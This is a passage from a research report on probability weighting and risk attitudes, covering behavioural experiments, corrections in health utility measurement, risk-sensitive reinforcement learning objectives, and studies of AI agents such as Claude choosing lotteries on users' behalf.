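Online, people with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices in 27% of responses and dropped the independence axiom in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for people with below-average scores. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that this is only a correlation, but it is not what one would expect if violations of independence were mistakes that people correct when they reflect.

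Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, made the principles easier to understand by breaking independence into six simpler ones and using only chances of 25% and 50%. Their participants, 596 Cornell students, made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, in which the same options appeared in different forms. For example, a participant might see a two-stage lottery, and later a one-stage lottery with the same final chances. If she chose differently, the program showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change one, both or neither.

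Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. Circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The estimated variance of random error in their answers dropped by 70%, but average risk aversion showed no sign of a systematic change. The risk aversion estimate assumes expected utility, so it cannot show whether people's weighting of probabilities became closer to linear.

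These changes are much larger than those for independence in Ohio, so the procedure may have pushed people towards consistency. Benjamin and colleagues also asked participants to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Participants changed only 1.9% of these pairs, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make people change their answers. But showing people that their answers conflict also suggests that the answers should agree, and the consistent pairs do not test the effect of that suggestion. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the methods in this field as involving some form of "education" or "preaching".

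Pressure to be consistent cannot be the whole explanation, because participants resisted one of the six principles throughout. Roughly, this principle is that outcomes that could have happened but did not should make no difference to a choice. The woman who missed the 100 would have to violate it to keep to her plan, because she would choose the sure 30 if the 100 had never been possible. For the other five principles, the results suggest that most violations were mistakes by the students' own standards. The results provide little evidence about choices with a 1% or 5% chance of disaster, because no probability tested was below 25%.

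An assistant could use a similar procedure without deciding in advance which theory is right. It could show a user two of her answers that conflict, let her change either or neither, and ask again a few weeks later. The assistant would then have better reason to treat any weighting that remained as her own.

### Removing the weighting

Some decision analysts take the firmer view that people ought to maximise expected utility, and that probability weighting and loss aversion distort the answers from which an analyst works out their utilities. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes estimating w and the degree of loss aversion, removing their effects from the answers, and then basing advice on expected utility, without w.

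Suppose a patient with chronic pain is considering an operation that could cure or kill her. Doctors often measure the utility of an illness with a standard gamble, in which they ask the patient what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as staying ill. If she says 90%, expected utility theory gives her present condition a utility of 0.90, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

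The correction assumes that she treats her present condition as the reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − H, where H is the utility of living with the pain, and death is a loss of H. She is indifferent when

w⁺(p) × (1 − H) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × H

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is the loss-aversion factor. This rearranges to

H = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

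With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the 90% chance of a cure has a weight of 0.71, the 10% chance of death has a weight of 0.17, and the loss aversion coefficient λ is 2.25. The utility of living with the pain is then 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.38), about 0.65. Removing only the probability weighting would give 0.80, and removing only loss aversion would give 0.81.

Suppose the operation offers a 75% chance of full health and a 25% chance of death. An adviser who takes the patient's answer at face value recommends against it, because she said she would need a 90% chance of full health, while an adviser who corrects her answer recommends it. The correction saves her from years of pain if her caution was a distortion, but if she cares about the worst case in the way Buchak defends, it overrules her on how much risk to accept. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory could still correct for loss aversion,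 which the theory does not include, and leave her risk weighting unchanged.

The advice also depends on having the right correction. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, whose experiment is described below, found less distortion than Tversky and Kahneman, with a median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses and a median λ of 2. With these values, the utility of living with the pain is 0.77, and the adviser should instead recommend against the operation. Estimates of w vary a lot between methods and over time, so an assistant could easily do harm by using a correction based on a poor measurement or on another person's.

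### Whether corrected answers agree

The best evidence for the correction is that it can reconcile measurements that should agree but do not. In the 2001 experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues measured people's utilities both by asking for probabilities and by asking for sure amounts. The two sets of results conflicted under expected utility, and the correction removed the conflict.

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) applied the idea to two common ways of measuring how bad an illness is, the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period of illness. This involves no probabilities, so probability weighting cannot affect their answers, but loss aversion and the curvature of utility over years of life can. The researchers measured all three influences separately for each of 97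 students in Rotterdam and corrected each student's answers accordingly.

| Health state | Gamble, raw | Time trade-off, raw | Gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Middle | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Worst | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

After the correction, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. When Lipman and colleagues instead fitted standard formulas to each student's curves, gaps of about 0.1 remained, so the result depends on the details of the method here too.

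Two methods can agree and both be wrong. The standard Dutch value for the mildest state, from a national sample, is 0.88, and the corrected values are much further from it than the raw ones. The students differ from the general population and were asked different questions, but a utility of about 0.5 is surprisingly low for a mild health problem. An adviser using it would recommend curing the problem with an operation that carries a 45% risk of death. Lipman and colleagues themselves call for more validation before anyone relies on the corrected values.

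An assistant may be able to avoid some corrections by asking people to compare two risky options, instead of a risky option and a certain one. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, compared five methods with 65 students in Murcia. Prospect theory improved on expected utility when one option was certain, but added nothing when both were risky, because expected utility already gave consistent results. For example, a patient might say that a 35% chance of living with her illness is as good as a 28% chance of living in full health, with death as the alternative in both cases. Dividing 0.28 by 0.35 gives the illness a utility of 0.80, with no need to measure w. This method measures u more cleanly, but it still assumes expected utility, so it doesn't show that advice should ignore w.

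In their 2001 proposal, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend correction by formula as a fallback for cases where the analyst cannot work through the biases with the client. Human analysts seldom have time for such discussions, but an AI assistant could have them with every user.

### Acting for a user

Even a considered attitude to risk may not be the one an assistant should use. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people, Nate and Kate, choosing between a fashionable restaurant and a mediocre one. Both consider the fashionable one more than twice as good, and both put the chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that maximised expected utility would send both to the fashionable restaurant, and Kate could reasonably complain that it had not done what she wanted.

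Their report, which OpenAI funded, describes two ways to think about such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good outcomes, and its developers should set its caution or keep it within narrow limits. They compare AI agents with people who act for others. A personal assistant works out with the client how to act, whereas a lawyer must also follow professional standards that the client cannot waive.

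The proxy model suits choices like Kate's, in which the user bears the consequences and knows what she prefers. It requires an accurate measurement of w, because an AI with the wrong w does not act as the user's proxy. According to Benjamin and colleagues, human financial advisers usually assess only how cautious a client is compared with other people, using questions that have no clear connection to the formal theory. The tool model is more natural where other people are at risk, since a driver who likes taking chances has no right to a car that brakes late. An AI that takes reckless risks can also expose its developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. Many assistants will need to combine the two models, copying the user's attitude to risk within limits that the developer sets.

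### Many users at once

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma asks whether an AI system should act as a proxy for the individual user or for those who control many copies of it, such as its designers or regulators. The answer can change which choice is right, even if everyone involved is equally cautious.

Suppose 10,000 users each choose between a sure 30 and an 80% chance of 45, and all of them have w(p) = p². Each user prefers the sure 30. A developer choosing for all of them compares a sure total of 300,000 with a total that, if the gambles are independent, is almost certain to lie between 354,000 and 366,000. With the same w, the developer prefers the gambles by a wide margin. But about 2,000 users would end up with nothing, and the higher total does not help them unless the others share their winnings.

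For consumer choices this favours the individual's point of view, because the user bears the loss. That point of view is less clearly right for an AI system that allocates ambulances, because the public may care most about how many people survive over a year. The developer's calculation also depends on the risks being independent. If all 10,000 assistants bought the same share, their gambles would succeed or fail together, so the developer would face one large gamble.

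### When the user's attitude is unknown

There are no measurements yet for a new user. In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes that someone choosing for another person should assume, unless they know otherwise, that the person has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her reason is that exposing someone else to a risk requires a justification that person could not reasonably reject, and a cautious person could reasonably reject one based on the average preference. The assumption is therefore not a guess about what the person is probably like.

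If reasonable attitudes range from w(p) = p to w(p) = p², an assistant following this principle would take the sure 30 for every new user. It would give up a sixth of the average payoff each time, including for the many people who would rather gamble. An assistant could ask the user about a choice of dinner, and so much caution seems hard to justify when the stakes are very small. The principle makes most sense for serious harms that cannot be undone.

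It also leaves open what counts as knowing a person's attitude to risk, since a single task is an unreliable guide to it. Buchak's reasoning suggests that the assistant should require better evidence of that attitude before taking a larger risk on the person's behalf than a smaller one.

### How people choose for each other

An assistant trained on human decisions would learn partly from choices people make for others. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 71 papers, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people take slightly more risk for others than for themselves, with an average difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

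*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016), by Ola Andersson and colleagues, reports an experiment with adults from the general Danish population. Participants made the same choices for others as for themselves when no loss was possible, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. Some of the caution people show about their own losses may therefore be an emotional reaction that they would set aside if they were calmer, which would support correcting for it. But participants may also have taken other people's losses less seriously than they should have. The matching choices when no loss was possible suggest that risk weighting is not just a reaction to having one's own money at stake.

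In policies that affect many people, a weight on bad outcomes can express a concern for fairness rather than caution. In *Estimating sign-dependent societal preferences for quality of life*, Attema, Brouwer and colleagues (2015) applied prospect theory to choices about other people's health and allowed for equity weighting, which is extra concern for how benefits and harms are distributed. Someone may give the worst-off 5% of patients extra weight to be fair to them, even if no chance is involved. An AI that learned w from such choices and used it to invest one person's savings would treat a concern for fairness as a fear of losing money.

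## Writing a measured weighting into an AI objective

Suppose a developer has measured a user's weighting function, the user endorses it, and an AI agent has to act on it. The RDU formula is enough for a single choice between lotteries. But an agent usually acts in many steps, and engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step, and training searches for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest average return, where the return is the total reward. A rank-dependent agent would instead maximise the RDU value of the return. It needs the whole distribution of possible returns to do this, because the weight of each return depends on the chance of getting a higher one.

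### The limits of step-by-step rewards

Even diminishing marginal value is hard to express as a reward for each step. Suppose the utility of a day's earnings is the square root of the total, and an agent can earn 100 in the morning and 100 in the afternoon. The first 100 it earns has a utility of 10, and the second adds about 4. The reward for earning 100 in the afternoon should be about 4 if the agent also earned 100 in the morning, and 10 if it earned nothing. An ordinary reward function cannot give different rewards in these two cases if the agent's situation in the afternoon is otherwise the same.

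*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this, assuming that each step's reward counts at least half as much as the one before. If two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. So no reward function can turn the return into its square root or logarithm. An exception is an environment where different paths never lead to the same situation, so each situation reveals its history. A designer who knows such an environment in detail can write a suitable reward, but it may not work in other environments.

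The theorem is about curved utility, and probability weighting creates a further problem. Letting the reward depend on the whole history so far would solve the problem with the square root, but not the one with w. Suppose a woman has a straight-line u and w(p) = p². A sure 25 and an even chance of 100 or nothing are both worth 25 to her. If a coin toss decides which she gets, she has a 25% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of nothing, which is worth only 18.75 to her. An agent that maximises average reward must value a coin toss between two equally good plans exactly as much as either plan, so no reward function can make it rank all plans as she does.

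Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that picks a fixed action in each situation, there is still a reward function that makes that policy come out best. But the designer would have to know the right policy already, and the reward could rank the other policies wrongly. Those errors matter because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment.

### Weighting each step or the total

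An agent can make choices that are worse by a person's own weighting if we take the shortcut of keeping the usual training method and applying w at each decision to whatever the agent may still earn. Suppose the same woman's agent faces ten rounds, and in each it can take a sure 30 or toss a coin for 100 or nothing. In the last round, the toss is worth 25 to it, so it takes the 30. In the ninth round, that future 30 is added to every outcome, so the agent takes the sure 30 again, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agent ends up with 300. Tossing the coin in all ten rounds would be worth about 412 to her by her own weighting, because good and bad tosses would partly cancel out.

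In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) call a risk measure static if it applies once to the return of the whole run. They warn that applying a fixed measure at every step often makes agents too cautious. The resulting policy may not be the best for the whole run, or even under a "dynamic" measure, which values each step's reward together with the already adjusted value of all later steps. A developer who takes w from a questionnaire therefore also has to decide whether to apply it to the whole run or to each step. If the woman's answers were about her total winnings, the agent should not apply the w estimated from them to each round.

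An agent choosing among a few complete plans can avoid most of these difficulties. It can simulate each plan many times, sort the final results, compute the plan's RDU value and commit to the plan with the highest value. This works for three itineraries, but not for a year of investment decisions, where each plan has to specify what to do after every possible market movement and there are too many plans to simulate.

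### Learning the distribution and tracking the past

For longer problems, researchers use distributional reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of its average, often as a list of equally likely levels. This makes w simple to apply. With ten levels and w(p) = p², the worst level has a weight of 0.19, the next 0.17, and so on down to 0.01 for the best.

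The other technique gives the agent a record of its past rewards. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this record the stock in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Without discounting, the stock is a running total that can start at any number the designer chooses. For example, an agent trained to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible will collect three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. The researchers used this technique to train a single agent to reach various requested scores in the video game Pong.

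With both techniques, an agent can maximise the expected value of any function of its total, at least in tasks of limited length without discounting. But the method requires that if one plan is at least as good as another from every possible starting situation, it is also at least as good when the starting situation is random. Rank-dependent weights generally violate this condition, as does the woman in the previous section who planned to gamble and then preferred the sure 30. Pires and colleagues prove that for any objective that violates it, in some environment, choosing the best-looking action at each step gives a worse result than the best plan. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which extends the approach to other ways of discounting the future, relies on the same condition.

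### Conditional value-at-risk

One kind of rank-dependent weighting has a well-known solution. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. It is the RDU value with a straight-line u and a particular w, which for a worst share α is

w(p) = 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and (p − 1 + α)/α otherwise

For the lottery in the first section, with a 5% chance of 200, a 90% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 0, the worst 10% is half 0s and half 100s, so the CVaR is 50. The formula gives the same answer, because w(0.95) = 0.5. This w is convex and therefore pessimistic, but it is extreme because it gives no weight to the best 90% of results. Raising the top prize from 200 to 2 million would therefore leave the value at 50.

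CVaR can also be written as the maximum, over all possible targets b, of

b + (1/α) × the average of min(return − b, 0)

The second term penalises any shortfall below the target. In the example, a target of 100 gives 100 + 10 × 0.05 × (−100) = 50, and any other target gives less. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall. This is an expected-utility problem, which the agent can solve by keeping a running total. The designer then searches for the best target. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this approach in 2011, and Pires and colleagues adapt it to distributional methods.

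The target commits the agent to a plan in which its attitude to risk depends on its results so far. Once the total is certain to end below the target, every further unit reduces the shortfall equally, so the agent maximises the average. After good luck, it becomes more cautious to avoid falling below the target. An investment assistant of this kind would take more risk after heavy losses. That is consistent with the user's attitude at the start, but she might strongly object when she saw it happen. Moghimi and Ku calculate the attitude to risk that the plan implies at each later stage, which an assistant could at least use to warn her.

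They also extend the method to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs for different worst shares. These cover many pessimistic curves, including w(p) = p². The agent now maximises a concave function of the total instead of using a single target. The algorithm finds a good policy for one such function, updates the function using that policy's returns, and repeats. Each full round does at least as well as the last, but the convergence result does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, adapt the approach to training on a fixed set of past data, which could allow developers to prepare policies for several risk profiles without trying anything risky in the real world.

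These methods do not work for inverse-S curves. They require the weight per unit of probability to be highest for the worst results and never rise towards the best, but an inverse-S curve also gives extra weight to the best results. They also require this weight to be bounded, and Prelec's curve with α below 1 becomes infinitely steep at certainty. Other methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that seems to raise its weighted value over many simulated runs. Prashanth and colleagues brought CPT into reinforcement learning in 2016, and *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) is more recent work on such objectives. Direct adjustment can handle more shapes of w, but in general it may settle on a policy that is better only than similar policies.

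### Learning values and weights together

Developers often learn a reward function by asking people to compare two possible behaviours. They usually model these choices with the logit rule from the section on statistical estimation, using expected utility as the value of each option. If people weight probabilities, developers who use this model can mistake the effects of that weighting for people's values.

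Suppose a user is indifferent between a delivery robot that takes one minute longer and one that has a 1% chance of bumping into somebody. An expected-utility learner infers that a bump is as bad as 100 minutes of delay. But her answer also fits a straight-line u combined with Prelec's weighting curve with α = 0.65 and β = 1. In that case the 1% chance has a weight of 6.7%, and a bump is as bad as about 15 minutes of delay. If the direct route through a crowded corridor has a 20% chance of a bump, a robot using the expected-utility estimate would take a detour of up to 20 minutes to avoid it, while she would accept a detour of only about four.

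*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested a learner that estimates both parts together. In the simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians and can choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of every run, including the distance to the nearest pedestrian, progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. The reward was a weighted sum of these features.

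Simulated users then compared actions. One maximised expected utility, and two followed CPT:

- The "T&K" user had parameter values from Tversky and Kahneman, including a loss-aversion factor of 2.25.
- The "Strong" user had a loss-aversion factor of 3 and more distorted weights.

One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the CPT parameters along with the weights of the five features. Tung and colleagues scored each learner by its regret in new scenes, meaning how much worse its chosen action was than the best one by the user's standards.

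The expected-utility learner did best with the expected-utility user, because the CPT learner's extra parameters only slowed it down. With both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. This supports the worry about mistaking weights for values, but it was an easy test for the CPT learner, since the simulated users followed the theory it assumed. Low regret also does not prove that the CPT learner separated values from weights correctly, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same choices in similar scenes but different choices elsewhere.

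The simulation also gives little information about rare collisions. With 50 runs per action, a collision with a true probability of 1% has about a 60% chance of never occurring, and if it does occur, its estimated probability is at least 2%. The "T&K" user is more extreme than Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, because the researchers put Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values into Prelec's formula. With the value for losses, 0.69, a 1% chance of the worst loss has a weight of 5.7% in Prelec's formula and 4.0% in Tversky and Kahneman's own.

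If joint learning works with real people, a robot could estimate separately how bad a collision is to its user and how she weights a small chance of one. Its developer could then keep the weighting or remove it, depending on who bears the risk. Developers do not have this choice with an expected-utility learner, because it builds the weighting into its estimates of her values, where they cannot see it.

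### Humanline

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses an inverse-S curve for a different purpose, training language models. Developers can train a model on feedback about answers it has just produced (online training) or on a fixed collection of answers from other sources (offline training). Online training usually gives better results but is slower and more expensive.

The researchers use prospect theory to explain why online training works better. They treat each possible answer as an outcome, and measure how good it is by how much more likely the model is to produce it than an earlier "reference" version was. They assume that people perceive the chances of these outcomes according to Tversky and Kahneman's curve, overestimating the chances of extreme outcomes and underestimating those of typical ones. They argue that the model's own recent answers, which online training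 uses, are closer to the distribution people perceive.

To imitate that distribution with any data, they first propose randomly ignoring some tokens (the pieces of words a model produces), at a rate controlled by the curve's parameter, γ. They prove that clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much a token can influence training, is a limiting case of this method. They recommend a simpler method, which regularly replaces the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier and limits the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities for a token before calculating the training loss.

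In a test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training. Adding the Humanline changes to offline training closed the gap. In a test on math problems, a small Qwen model could collect new answers 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

These results are useful for training, but they are weak evidence about how anyone weights outcomes. Liu and colleagues took the curve's shape from experiments with money rather than measuring it in the people the models were meant to serve, because they considered it infeasible to measure how people perceive the chances of so many possible answers. The recommended version uses fixed limits on the probability ratio instead of using γ directly, and they chose the limits, 0.22 and 4.48, because those values worked best. Most of the improvement came from updating the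 reference model, and the method also helped with mathematics, where the reward depended on correctness and format rather than on anyone's preferences. Much of the success could therefore come from comparing the model with a more recent version of itself, which would help regardless of how people perceive probabilities.

Also, Humanline weights the answers a model learns from, rather than the outcomes in a user's life. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a model trained this way would be more careful with the user's savings. Liu and colleagues list the assumption about the curve as a limitation and ask whether γ should be personalised.

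### Extrapolating to rare disasters

An objective needs a weight for every probability the agent may meet, including ones that no experimenter asked about. Suppose a user has a straight-line u and gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of 0.455. Prelec's curve with α = 0.65 and β = 1 fits this weight, and so does the power curve w(p) = p^1.137. The table shows the weight on a possible loss of $100,000 under each curve, and how much she would pay to avoid the risk.

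| Chance of the loss | Weight, Prelec | Weight, power | Would pay, Prelec | Would pay, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% | $54,500 | $54,500 |
| 10% | 20.7% | 11.3% | $20,700 | $11,300 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.1% | $4,900 | $1,140 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.11% | $1,120 | $114 |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.011% | $251 | $11 |

For small chances q of the worst outcome, the power curve's weight is close to 1.137 × q, so it overweights every rare disaster by about 14%. Prelec's curve gives a weight close to q^0.65, so the ratio of weight to chance more than doubles each time the chance becomes ten times smaller, and it grows without limit. An agent with Prelec's curve would pay eleven times the average loss to avoid a one-in-a-thousand disaster, while an agent with the power curve would pay only about 14% more than the average loss.

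In this example, asking about a 10% chance would easily distinguish the two curves. But other curves would still fit the answers to every question asked while giving disasters different weights. For example, a curve could follow Prelec's for chances of the worst outcome down to 5%, then make the weight proportional to the chance below that. Questions about chances of 5% or more could not distinguish it from Prelec's curve, but it gives a 0.1% chance of disaster a weight of 0.27% instead of 1.1%. Many of the experiments in this report did not go below 5%, and some stopped at 20% or 25%. Experimenters also cannot make participants pay $100,000. At probabilities as low as 0.1%, the agent's behaviour therefore depends mostly on which formula the analyst chose.

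The agent's prediction errors add to the problem. If it represents the distribution of returns by 100 equally likely levels, as in Moghimi and Ku's method, the lowest level is the return at the 0.5th percentile. A disaster with a 0.1% chance lies below that point and can be missing from the representation, and then no weighting function will make the agent avoid it. For catastrophic outcomes, estimating the risk separately and setting a fixed limit on it would be safer than relying on the tail of a fitted curve.

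### Passing on a range of curves

A developer could instead give the agent every curve that fits the user's answers. *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk* (Perny, Viappiani and Boukhatem, 2016) develops a method of this kind for choosing from a list of lotteries. For each lottery, the program calculates the maximum regret, which is the most that any other lottery could beat it by under any curve still possible. It recommends the lottery with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is still too large, the program asks the user to compare the recommended lottery with the one that could beat it by the most, and rules out the curves that contradict her answer.

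In simulations, about ten questions were enough to find the best of 1,000 lotteries, because the program did not need to know the whole curve. In *Incremental Decision Making Under Risk with the Weighted Expected Utility Model*, Gilbert, Benabbou and colleagues make the same point about a related theory, in which the distortion depends on the amounts at stake. But the simulated user in the first study had a known, straight-line u and never made a mistake. In some experiments, real people repeated their own choices only about 70% of the time, and one careless answer could permanently rule out a user's true curve.

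Suppose an assistant considers both curves in the table possible and has to decide whether to insure its user against the 0.1% risk for $600. If it buys the insurance and the power curve is right, she has paid $486 too much. If it declines and Prelec's curve is right, she has missed out on insurance worth $516 more than its price. To minimise the maximum regret, the assistant would buy at $600 but decline at $650. Under both curves, the insurance is worth buying at $50 and not worth buying at $2,000, so at those prices the decision doesn't depend on which curve is right.

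Another option is to give each curve a probability. *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2019) does this for rank-dependent weights in choices with several criteria rather than risks. Its program starts with a probability distribution over the weights, revises it after each answer and chooses questions to reduce expected regret. An unexpected answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out, so mistakes affect the result less.

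However, the assistant gains little from having a range if it just averages over the curves. For a fixed u, the average of a lottery's RDU values under several curves equals its RDU value under the average curve. With equal probabilities for the two curves in the table, the assistant would pay up to about $615 for the insurance, the same as with a single curve halfway between them. The range is more useful for deciding when to ask the user. If the price is between $114 and $1,120, the measurements don't settle whether to buy the insurance, and the assistant can show the user the actual policy and its price.

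The starting range of curves must also be wide enough. Perny and colleagues build their curves from smooth segments, which fit most of the usual shapes well but are least accurate for curves that are extremely steep near 0 or 1. An assistant using them could find that all its remaining curves lead to the same conclusion about a rare disaster only because steeper ones were never included.

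## Experiments in which an AI acts on a person's risk attitude

A user is more likely to give an assistant a few sentences about how cautious to be, or access to her past decisions, than a fitted weighting function. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these two kinds of information in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their 267 participants, US adults recruited online, chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing.

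One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, received only the instructions, and another received only the 13 choices. Both copies then chose one option from each of 13 new pairs. The participant chose from the same pairs without knowing that the researchers would compare the answers. Her bonus depended on one randomly drawn choice, which could be her own or one of the copies', so she had a reason to write useful instructions.

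Ellis and Huang also tested Claude with no information about the participant. They fitted an expected-utility model to each person's first 13 choices, using one parameter for the curvature of u and one for random error.

| Basis for the prediction | New choices matched | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no information | 65% | 8.5 |
| Claude, written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| Claude, 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |
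| Expected-utility model, 13 earlier choices | 75% | 9.8 |

Claude did better with a person's past choices than with instructions. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than half a question in 13. Even the best method improved Claude's score by little more than one question over knowing nothing about the person. Claude needed only two past choices to do as well as it did with the instructions, so most of the information came from very few answers.

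The problem seems to have been the instructions people wrote, rather than how Claude interpreted them. In an analysis of 147 participants, Claude used each person's instructions to predict the choices she had made just before writing them, and matched only 69%. When Claude instead wrote a description of each person's preferences from her choices, a second copy of Claude that saw only this description matched 74% of her new choices. So it was possible to describe people's preferences usefully, but most people did not do so in their instructions.

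The expected-utility model has no weighting function, yet it predicted as well as Claude. Ellis and Huang report similar results for CPT, so weighting did not noticeably improve the average prediction. This is weak evidence against weighting, because 13 choices are few for estimating extra parameters. The participants also saw each lottery's average payoff, which may have led them to weight probabilities less. The average could also hide better predictions for people whose choices expected utility cannot explain.

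### People with Allais-type patterns

Six of the 13 questions in each set tested for such choices. In one, people chose between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4, and in another, between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Expected utility theory rules out choosing the $3 option in one pair and the $4 option in the other, but someone with inverse-S weighting may do so, as in the earlier example of a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40.

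Ellis and Huang counted how many of four possible reversals each person showed, in either direction. About a quarter of the 147 participants showed none, and for them the two agents did equally well. With each additional reversal, the match rate fell by 4.4 percentage points for the agent using instructions and by 2.2 points for the agent using past choices. For someone with all four reversals, the match rate would therefore be about ten points higher with past choices, or a little over one question in 13.

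People who weight probabilities may find their own attitude hard to put into words, because a rule that treats the last few percentage points before certainty differently is harder to write down than "take the higher average". But carelessness would produce much the same result. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would show two of the four reversals on average, and no agent could predict her choices well. Ellis and Huang's regression controls for scores on a short intelligence test but not for how consistently each person chose, so the reversals do not identify the people for whom an assistant needs w.

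### Choosing the wrong agent

Participants also decided which agent should act for them, and they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. Of the 147 participants, 59% chose the agent that had their past choices. The others expected the agent that had their instructions to do 7.3 percentage points better, but it did 4.1 points worse.

Bad luck explains part of this. The two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three of the 13. When they disagree on a choice between two options, exactly one of them is right, so a four-point overall gap in accuracy means that the agent with past choices was right in about 58% of disagreements. With three disagreements, it would do better than the other agent for only about 62% of people. Someone who knew which agent was better on average would still often have picked the one that did worse for her. Luck cannot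 explain why people who trusted their instructions were wrong on average about which agent was better. It would be risky for a developer to leave the decision to users without showing them some test results.

Giving Claude both instructions and past choices did not solve the problem. It matched 72% with both, less than the 75% it matched with past choices alone in the same analysis, because it followed the instructions in two-thirds of the cases where the two conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in about half of these cases and did about as well with both as with past choices alone.

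### What a match rate leaves out

The 74% match rate should be judged against people's own consistency, which is imperfect. In Richard's Moldovan experiment, participants who saw a question twice gave the same answer about 70% of the time. Suppose a participant picks the option she prefers 82% of the time and the other option by mistake the rest of the time. She will then repeat her answer in 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of cases. An agent that knew her preferences perfectly would match 82% of her choices, the highest rate possible. If Ellis and Huang's participants were like her, past choices took Claude about halfway from the match rate with no information to this ceiling. But Ellis and Huang never repeated a question exactly, and some of their questions were easy, so the ceiling in their experiment is unknown.

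Match rates also count every mistake equally. In one of the new questions, the worse option paid $7.50 less on average than the better one. In another, the average payoffs differed by 7 cents. An agent that got only the first question wrong would have the same match rate as one that got only the second wrong, but its mistake would cost the user about a hundred times as much on average.

A match rate also doesn't distinguish a preference from a mistake. If a participant accidentally chose a lottery that was worse in every respect, an agent had to make the same mistake to score a match. Someone may have written "always take the higher average" because she wanted the agent to be more disciplined than she was. Ellis and Huang treat the later choices as correct, which is a natural standard for prediction. The instructions might have done better if the standard were what people would endorse after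 thinking it over.

The new questions also closely resembled the old ones. All of them offered gains, with a top prize of $47, so the 74% is weak evidence of how an agent would insure someone's house.

### Ratings instead of lotteries

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers learn people's risk attitudes from their general descriptions of themselves and records of what they actually do, rather than by fitting theories to their hypothetical choices between lotteries. They argue that the fitted parameters depend too much on the amounts, probabilities and context, and that people facing real stakes are often more cautious than they say they would be.

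Their proposal starts with one question, which asks the user to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answer puts her in one of five classes, and the developer prepares an agent for each class. Experts label the possible actions by how risky they are, or the developer ranks them using data. For an international flight, for example,

- a user who answers 0 or 1 arrives at the airport six hours early,
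- one who answers 4 to 6 arrives three hours early, and
- one who answers 9 or 10 arrives an hour early.

The agent then adjusts to her bookings and her comments on them. It applies what it learns about flights only to flights, so her preference for tight connections would not lead it to take more risks with her health.

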